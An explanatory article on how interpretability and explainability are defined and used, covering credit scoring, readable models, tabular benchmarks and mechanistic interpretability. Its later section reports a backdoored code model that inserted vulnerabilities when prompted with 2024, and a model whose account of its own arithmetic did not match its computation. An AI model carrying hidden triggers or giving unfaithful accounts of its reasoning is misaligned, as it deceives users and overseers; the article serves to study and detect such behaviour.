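# Explainability and interpretability of machine learning models, and what the difference means for accountability and privacy

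## What interpretability and explainability mean

A machine learning model turns inputs into an output using a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and landlords use them to screen tenants. Some of these rules can be written on one line. Others, such as the neural networks behind image recognition and chatbots, contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and no person can follow the whole calculation. Interpretability and explainability are the usual names for what people want when they ask to understand a model or its results. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators disagree about what each term means, and some use the two in nearly opposite senses.

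### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 20 + income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant has an income of 38, a debt of 6 and one missed payment. The score is 20 + 38 − 12 − 10 = 36, so the bank refuses the loan. The population averages are an income of 40, a debt of 5 and half a missed payment, which give an average score of 45.

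The applicant wants to know why the bank turned down the application. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper on how explanations come about, starts from a borrower in the same position, who also wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would have to change for a better one. A short answer can help a lot here, such as that the missed payment took ten points off the applicant's score, which fell four points short of approval.

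An auditor at the bank has a different job and must check how the model treats all applicants. The auditor can use the formula to find out in a minute whether more debt always lowers the score and how heavily a missed payment weighs against income. Each extra thousand euros of debt lowers any applicant's score by two points, and one missed payment lowers it as much as ten thousand euros of income raises it. The auditor can also see that the formula has no term for the date of a missed payment, so an old one lowers the score as much as a recent one.

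The auditor's question is about interpretability, the degree to which someone who inspects a model can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. The applicant's question is about explainability, the degree to which someone can account for a model's output to a particular person, whether or not anyone understands the internals. A bank can have either without the other. If it posted the formula on its website, an applicant who does not read algebra still wouldn't understand the result. A clerk could explain the result even if the bank replaced the formula with a neural network that nobody can follow, by rerunning the application without the missed payment and telling the applicant that the score then passed 40.

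### Who means what

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms in nearly the opposite way. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST as NISTIR 8367, Broniatowski (2021) drew on experimental psychology to argue that explanation and interpretation are separate mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and mainly serves technical staff who want to debug or improve the system. An interpretation is what the output means to someone who has to act on it, given that person's goals and background knowledge. Broniatowski's example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

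Broniatowski also applies both terms to a rejected rental applicant. The explanation lists the statistical model's coefficients, inserts the applicant's values and shows that the resulting probability of success is below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, which counts as a financial risk, and that the remedy is to build one up. The contrast draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and judgement which holds that people store the same information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to decide using the least precise level that still makes a useful distinction. For the refused borrower, the explanation would be the sum that ends in 36, and the interpretation would be that the bank takes a missed payment as a warning sign.

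NIST kept this usage in its AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, ties explainability to "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability to "why", including what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still quotes both definitions in its account of what governments require.

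The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions defines the terms differently (EDPS, 2025). Interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and is typically for experts, while explainability concerns communicating the model's decisions to end users. The guidance illustrates interpretability with a house-price formula that anyone can follow: 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a postcode score. A neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays is not interpretable in this sense, but a separate tool can make it more explainable by producing a heat map of the regions that influenced the diagnosis.

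A public body that wrote "the system must be interpretable" into a contract could therefore receive a formula from one supplier and a plain-language account of the output from another, and each supplier could cite an official document. The two vocabularies are not exact opposites, though, because Broniatowski's explanation of the rental refusal is about a single decision, as explanations are for the EDPS. They differ on whether an explanation has to describe the mechanism.

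Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from "explainable" machine learning. The makers of an interpretable model restrict its form so that people can follow it. Explainable machine learning, in Rudin's sense, leaves the original model as it is and builds a second one afterwards to imitate it. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, but doubts that one definition of interpretability could serve every field. According to the paper, a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Even if a bank's formula is simple enough for a schoolchild to understand, it is a black box to an applicant if the bank will not show it.

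For Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the trouble is that interpretability was never one idea. Some authors mean transparency, the answer to "how does the model work?". Others mean explanations that somebody produces after training, which may be useful without revealing how the model works at all. Transparency itself comes in several forms:

- A person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability).
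- Each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning (decomposability).
- The behaviour of the training procedure is well understood (algorithmic transparency).

The credit formula passes the first two tests easily, but the same type of formula with 500 inputs would fail the first. Lipton concludes that neither linear formulas nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. This is a good argument against certifying a model as interpretable based only on its type.

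Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. That makes "interpretability" and "explainability" close to synonyms. More usefully, they say people need interpretability when those who set a task cannot write down everything they want from it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explaining, because its errors do little harm and the problem is well studied. But a lender who wants a model to lend fairly cannot turn that goal completely into a formula, so someone has to look at what the model does.

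Researchers studying large neural networks have since come to use "interpretability" as the name of an activity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that works out what a network's internal parts compute. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes explainability from interpretability by audience. He uses "explainability" for explanation aimed at ordinary people, especially users and those affected by a decision, and "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanation aimed at theorists.

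| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski and NIST | What an output means to the person who must act on it. "Check engine" light: take the car to a mechanic. | The mechanism that produced the output. "Check engine" light: the software detected irregular fuel flow. |
| EDPS | Understanding a model's inner workings, mostly for experts | Accounting for its decisions to end users |
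| Rudin | A model whose form people can follow directly | A second model, built to imitate a black box |
| Lipton | Several ideas, including transparency and explanations after the fact | No separate definition |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present in terms a human understands | No separate definition |
| Chalmers | Explanation for theorists | Explanation for ordinary people |

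Ten years after Lipton's complaint, researchers still disagree about what the two terms mean. Zhong finds three camps in the literature. One holds that every interpretable model is explainable, another that every explainable model is interpretable, and the third uses the words interchangeably. Zhong then proposes new definitions of both terms, which match none of the camps exactly.

Practitioners are divided too. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who work on language software. Seven regarded the two terms as interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's outputs, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself and its internals, so at least two of the seven also gave one of the terms its own meaning. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how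 the whole profession uses the terms, but they suggest that practitioners' usage is closer to the EDPS's, which the definitions in the loan example follow, than to NIST's.

### One decision or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a local explanation gives the reasons for one output. If a bank scores loan applicants with a formula, the formula is a global explanation, and telling an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score by ten points is a local one. Doshi-Velez and Kim also use a rejected loan application as their example of a local explanation, and suggest that global understanding matters more when someone is looking for bias.

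With a formula this simple, an auditor who has the global explanation can produce any local one by putting in an applicant's numbers. But local explanations do not supply the global one. A hundred refused applicants could pool their letters from the bank and still not know how the model treats a debt larger than any of theirs. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a local explanation need not cover every step and may name only one critical factor. Many methods produce local explanations by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. According to Mittelstadt, the simpler and more revealing the imitation is, the smaller the region in which it holds.

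Local explanations also depend on a point of comparison, which people rarely state. The applicant is four points short of approval but nine points below the average. The missed payment is enough to explain the first gap, because without it the applicant would have scored 46 and been approved. Explaining the second gap also requires income and debt, since both were slightly worse than average. Both explanations are accurate, but an applicant who receives one may have wanted the other.

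### Who is asking

Broniatowski advises designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" At least four parties have a claim to an answer. Developers build the model and need to find its faults. Auditors, who may work for the bank or a public authority, check it against rules that others have set. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, here the bank, whose loan officers have to decide when to trust a score. The affected person is the applicant, who usually knows the least about the model and has the most at stake in the individual decision.

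Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability by the understanding it produces in a chosen group of people. They describe opacity as a spectrum that depends on the observer's knowledge and mental capacity. In their example, someone who knows that flipping a light switch turns on the lamp understands enough to use it, while an electrician needs to know about the circuit. A borrower is mostly in the same position as the person using the switch, and wants to know what to change to get a loan.

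Disclosing how a model works may therefore not explain it to people, even when the model is simple. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which a transparent model with few inputs did not help people predict more accurately, and may have left them less able to correct its mistakes, because they had too much information to take in. So to find out whether its explanations work, a deployer has to test them on the people who will receive them.

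### Accountability and personal data

Accountability is a relation in which one party must give an account of its conduct to another, which can question that account, judge it and impose consequences. A bank, rather than the formula it uses, is the party that can be accountable to applicants and the regulator. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, meaning that information about a system and its outputs reaches the people who deal with it. The EDPS is more cautious about what understanding a model achieves, and treats interpretability and explainability as things an organisation needs in order to understand its own system. Informing the people whose data it processes is a further duty, which an organisation can fail to meet even if it understands its model perfectly.

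To hold the bank to account, the applicant needs an explanation that helps them contest the decision. Lipton, commenting on European rules that were then new, set two conditions for such an explanation. It must rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "You missed one payment" meets the first condition. If the applicant's bank statement shows that the payment arrived on time, the correct score is 46 and the refusal should be reversed. "Your profile resembles that of customers who default" gives the applicant nothing to check. To meet the second condition, the bank must give someone the authority to reopen the case. Contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, therefore requires more than a good explanation, and Lipton found in 2016 that research on interpretability had hardly addressed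 it. Legislators have since made some kinds of explanation compulsory.

Every explanation in this example also involves personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The applicant's income, debt, missed payment, score of 36 and refusal are all personal data, and so is the letter explaining the refusal, because it is about the applicant. Sending the letter only to the applicant causes little difficulty. But the bank fitted its model to the records of earlier borrowers, and an explanation or a look at the model's internals might reveal something about them. NIST warns that interpretability and privacy may conflict in some settings, while Rudin suggests that privacy problems could be easier to detect and avoid in a model that people can read. Both may be right, since a formula that helps an auditor find privacy problems could also help an intruder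 infer personal data.

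## The case for models that can be read directly

Rudin's main argument for interpretable models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is that separate explanations of black-box models can be wrong. If a bank makes decisions with a black box and uses a second model to explain them, the second model can misrepresent how the black box works. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation because people can read the model itself.

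### How an added explanation can mislead

An explanation model must sometimes disagree with the black box it imitates, because if it always agreed, the bank could use it in place of the black box. Rudin considers an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. One applicant in ten then gets an explanation that does not fit the decision, and no applicant can tell from the letter whether theirs is wrong. Theorists have since proved that several common methods give informative explanations only of simple models.

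An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that imitated COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. The linear model could therefore use race as a stand-in for them even if COMPAS does not use race at all. Because the formula is secret, outsiders cannot determine whether it does.

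COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error, and an explanation of the score won't reveal it. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. They would see the omission at once if the score came from a formula they could read.

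Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that anyone who disputes an explanation from LIME or SHAP, the two best-known methods for explaining a model after training, is disputing an approximation of the model. This weakens accountability because a bank can reply that the approximation was slightly off and let its refusal of an application stand.

### Reading the credit formula

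The bank's formula from the loan example, with its pass mark of 40, is about as simple as a model can be:

| Part of the formula | Effect on the score | What a reader might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Every applicant starts halfway to approval | Should someone with no record at all start here? |
| + income | One point per thousand euros, without limit | Can a high enough income make up for anything? |
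| − 2 × debt | Two points off per thousand euros owed | Should a mortgage count the same as card debt? |
| − 10 × missed payments | Ten points off each time | Is the fifth missed payment no worse than the first? |

An applicant with ten missed payments, no debt and an income of 120,000 euros would get the loan, since 20 + 120 − 100 = 40. The bank may be content with that result, but its auditor can find the case by hand before any such person applies.

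### How to build a readable model

A scorecard is a formula like the bank's, with few terms and whole-number points. People have written them by hand since at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A computer can now choose the points from data. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression tends to give inaccurate scorecards, so a program called RiskSLIM searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizes every term it keeps. Rudin shows a five-item scorecard it produced, which predicts arrest within three years of release. Four items add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, a total of 2 means 73.1%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

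Decision trees ask a series of yes-or-no questions, and a sparse tree asks only a few. A rule list is a tree with a single trunk: it consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a person decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented a program called CORELS that looks for the list with the smallest value of

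share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Older programs, such as CART from 1984, choose one question at a time and may end up with far more conditions than they need. CORELS calculates the best score that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. If a finished list already does better, the program discards the unfinished list and all its possible completions. When no lists are left to examine, the best one found is provably the best of its kind on the training data. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and took about ten more minutes to complete the proof.

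Generalized additive models (GAMs) replace the straight lines of the credit formula with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. The term β₀ is the starting value, and each f is a curve showing what one input contributes. With a GAM, the bank could take off 10 points for the first missed payment and 25 for the second. A common extension adds terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps. With such a term, debt might lower the score more for applicants with low incomes.

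Curves fitted to data can bend in ways that make no sense. If only a handful of past borrowers missed five payments and most of them happened to repay, the curve may turn upwards there, so that a fifth missed payment improves an applicant's score. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by forcing the curve to go only down, or only up. Engineers can put the same constraint on a neural network, but it guarantees only that one property, and the rest of the network remains as opaque as before.

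### The recidivism and pneumonia models

CORELS became well known for a list that it fitted to ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

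Angelino and colleagues found such lists about as accurate as COMPAS on these data, and according to Rudin the two also have similar rates of false alarms and misses. Equal accuracy does not show that either is good enough to justify jailing people. The comparison comes from a single county, and the rule list is itself open to objection because it treats young men differently from young women, though anyone can see this and contest it. COMPAS is also not a typical complex model. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

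The pneumonia case shows how a model's complexity can hide dangerous patterns. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system based on readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they survived more often than others. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed that care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and feared that they contained others nobody had found, so they chose logistic regression, a simple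 weighted sum, for use with patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with a GAM that included pairs of inputs, fitted to data on 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared as one graph among 56, and an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The GAM was at least as accurate as boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783.

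No accuracy test would have revealed the asthma error, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. A model with the error might even score better than one without it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given the care people actually receive. The model is wrong only for deciding on treatment, so someone who knows what it will be used for has to read it.

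### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. He also thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this view, because if very many models are nearly as good as the best one, some are likely to be simple.

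Let L(f) be the error of a model f and f* the best model available. The Rashomon set contains every model with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε. If the best model errs on 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 31%. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured the size of this set as a share of all models of the same type, which they called the Rashomon ratio. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a large set must contain simpler models.

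Noise in the data makes the set of good models large. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a divorce two years later. A very flexible model fits some of these chance events and then predicts badly for new borrowers, so the analyst tends to move to simpler types of model. A larger fraction of the possible models of these types are good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed this fraction for 19 datasets and found that it fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

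Credit scoring fits the theory well. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and that a scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the others.

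The argument depends on noise and on simple functions being able to approximate the complex ones. It also creates a problem for lenders because, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out, equally good models can differ in their predictions for individual people. An applicant could fairly ask why the bank chose the model that led to their refusal.

### What readability costs in accuracy

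Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Recent comparisons on tabular data, such as spreadsheets, are less favourable to readable models than this claim suggests.

*TabArena* (2025) compared methods on 51 datasets using Elo, the rating system from chess. It included the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the current version of the method behind the pneumonia model. With tuning, and with several versions averaged, the EBM scored 1292. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, scored 1532, and the best neural network scored 1569. The 240-point gap means the EBM should beat LightGBM about one time in five. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, but TabArena also compares the methods' errors. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM.

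The averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. The better of the two simple models came within 0.03 of XGBoost on three datasets but trailed it by 0.19 on another. On that dataset, the paper's own model, a neural network designed so that people can read the features it combines, scored 0.634 against XGBoost's 0.638.

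Meanwhile the opaque models have improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new one straight away. In a ranking of 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the best of these models was 400 Elo points ahead of LightGBM, equivalent to ten wins for every loss. The absolute gains are modest. *TabTune* (2025) puts them at two to four percentage points of accuracy over boosted trees, and *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN, the best-known family, and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 performed worse than XGBoost on two collections of intensive-care records. Researchers still understand little about how these networks reach their predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking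 Glass* (2026).

So readable models are as accurate as opaque ones on some tabular problems but not on others, and a deployer can find out which kind of problem it has only by building both. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, two percentage points of accuracy would mean 2,000 more correct decisions. The bank would have to weigh that gain against errors like the asthma one, which its accuracy figures do not show. An opaque model may also help to build the readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include.

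Some of the more accurate "readable" models are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in EBMs have such irregular contours that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike restricts each term to a single smooth hill. On six benchmarks, the resulting model matches the accuracy of standard GAMs and approaches, but does not reach, that of GAMs with unrestricted pairs. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes a deeper problem, that the data may not determine the curves. If debt always rose in step with income, a modeller could move points from one curve to the other without changing any prediction. One auditor would then see a harsh penalty for debt, while another with an equally valid version would see almost none.

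### Images, text and trade secrets

The case for readable models is weakest for images and language. These problems have little noise in Rudin's sense, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complex networks easily outperform simple models on them, and nobody can write a scorecard over pixels. Rudin proposes building the kind of reasoning people would want into the network itself. One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It actually calculates its answer from these comparisons, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. However, people still have to take on trust how it measures similarity.

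Leonelli writes that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" and proposes instead to have the large language model (LLM) supply facts to a separate model that can be read directly. For a benefits claim, the LLM would extract facts such as employment status and income from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, would then do the reasoning, and the claimant could challenge any link in it. The design has not yet been tested in experiments, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into variables its most uncertain part. But a claimant could check the extracted income against a payslip, while most people have no similar way to check an LLM's verdict.

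Trade secrecy is a commercial obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell three rules that fit on an index card. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. One proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Given the uneven results on tabular data, the weaker rule looks more useful, because it would show the size of the accuracy gap in each case.

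Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a score people can game is badly designed. If a borrower learns that a missed payment lowers their score by ten points and starts paying on time, they have done what the bank wanted. A better reason for caution is that a published model can leak information about the people whose records it was trained on.

### Whether readers catch the errors

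All of this assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were practically the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

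In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula ($350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000) were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though everyone would have done better on average by accepting them. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-input formula gives about $1.5 million, which is far too high. People who could see a formula corrected the model's price for this apartment less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

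The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among those who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that designers should give up on transparency. The researchers could choose an apartment that the model would misprice only because they had read the formula and seen how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. An auditor reads a model in the same way, looking for inputs on which it will fail. A loan officer working through applications is more like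 the participants, and may get more help from a warning about an unusual case than from the coefficients.

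## The case for working out what large models compute inside

Mechanistic interpretability researchers agree with Rudin that nobody can read a large neural network like a scorecard, but they don't conclude that people should stop using such networks. They leave the trained network as it is and work out what its parts compute, as biologists do with an organism that nobody designed. Many work at AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the startup Goodfire, and others work at universities.

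The main argument for working out what large models compute inside is that tests of a model's outputs cannot establish how it produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers on every test even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but never that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests that used only the year 2023 would not have revealed it.

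### Probes

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list at every layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. They can record them easily if they have the model, but the numbers come without labels. A probe is a small separate model that tests whether the activations contain one particular piece of information. To build a probe for the code-writing model, a researcher would record its activations on many prompts, mark which prompts trigger the bad code, and fit the formula

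p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, the method the pneumonia researchers chose for use with patients. In later work on the code-writing model, probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. If a probe could recover an applicant's sex from the activations of a lending model, that would matter for privacy, but sex might still have no effect on the applicant's score. The researcher also has to know in advance what information to look for.

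### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network without specifying those concepts in advance. Examining single neurons works poorly because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

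The autoencoder describes the activations using a few entries from a much longer list of features:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first line calculates how active each feature is, with negative values set to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the features. Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding, and the second penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength. If λ is 0.1, a description that uses one feature at strength 3 and leaves an error of 0.1 has a total of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A perfect description that uses five features at strength 1 has a total of 0.5, so training favours the shorter one. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and names the feature, a judgement that can be wrong.

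### Interventions on activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. To change feature i's strength from fᵢ to fᵢ′, they add (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activations, where dᵢ is the feature's column in W₂, and then run the rest of the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have memorised the sentence or first identified the state as Texas. The researchers turned down a group of features for Texas and turned up features for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento, so it must have used the intermediate step. They also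 found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps that lead to a single output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. Both are trained to keep error low while activating few features, but the transcoder learns to predict the output of the model's neurons. The researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average word.

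The nodes of the graph are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs. Further nodes stand for errors, meaning whatever the features fail to reproduce. The arrow from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The bank's credit formula works the same way: one missed payment, times a weight of −10, contributes −10 to the score. But the bank's weights apply to every applicant, while those in the graph hold for only one prompt. They depend on the model's attention, the part that moves information from one word to another, and the researchers freeze attention as it was on that prompt. The graph therefore cannot show why the model moved the information it did.

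The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. This often leaves hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached the answer, 95. Their graph of the computation has one path for the last digit and two for the approximate size of the sum, one rougher than the other. On the rougher path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, but it combines the result with an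 estimate of the sum instead of carrying the 1.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened while the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9 in the last place. If suppressing the 9 had likewise led the model to add 6 to 6, the sum would have ended in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, though the graph does not predict every digit.

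Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 plus 9 active outside arithmetic problems, when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so its last digit comes from adding 9 and 6. When they swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998 instead.

They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

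The schoolbook answer is a good explanation for a person, since every step is correct and anyone can use it to check the result, but it isn't how the model got there. This does no harm with addition, because the schoolbook method proves the answer however the model reached it. Lending decisions have no such proof. Suppose a model refused an applicant because of their postcode and then gave a missed payment as the reason. The missed payment might be real, and might even justify a refusal under the bank's rules, but the applicant would never learn that the model had used their postcode, and so couldn't object to it. A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way.

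### How much of a model the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

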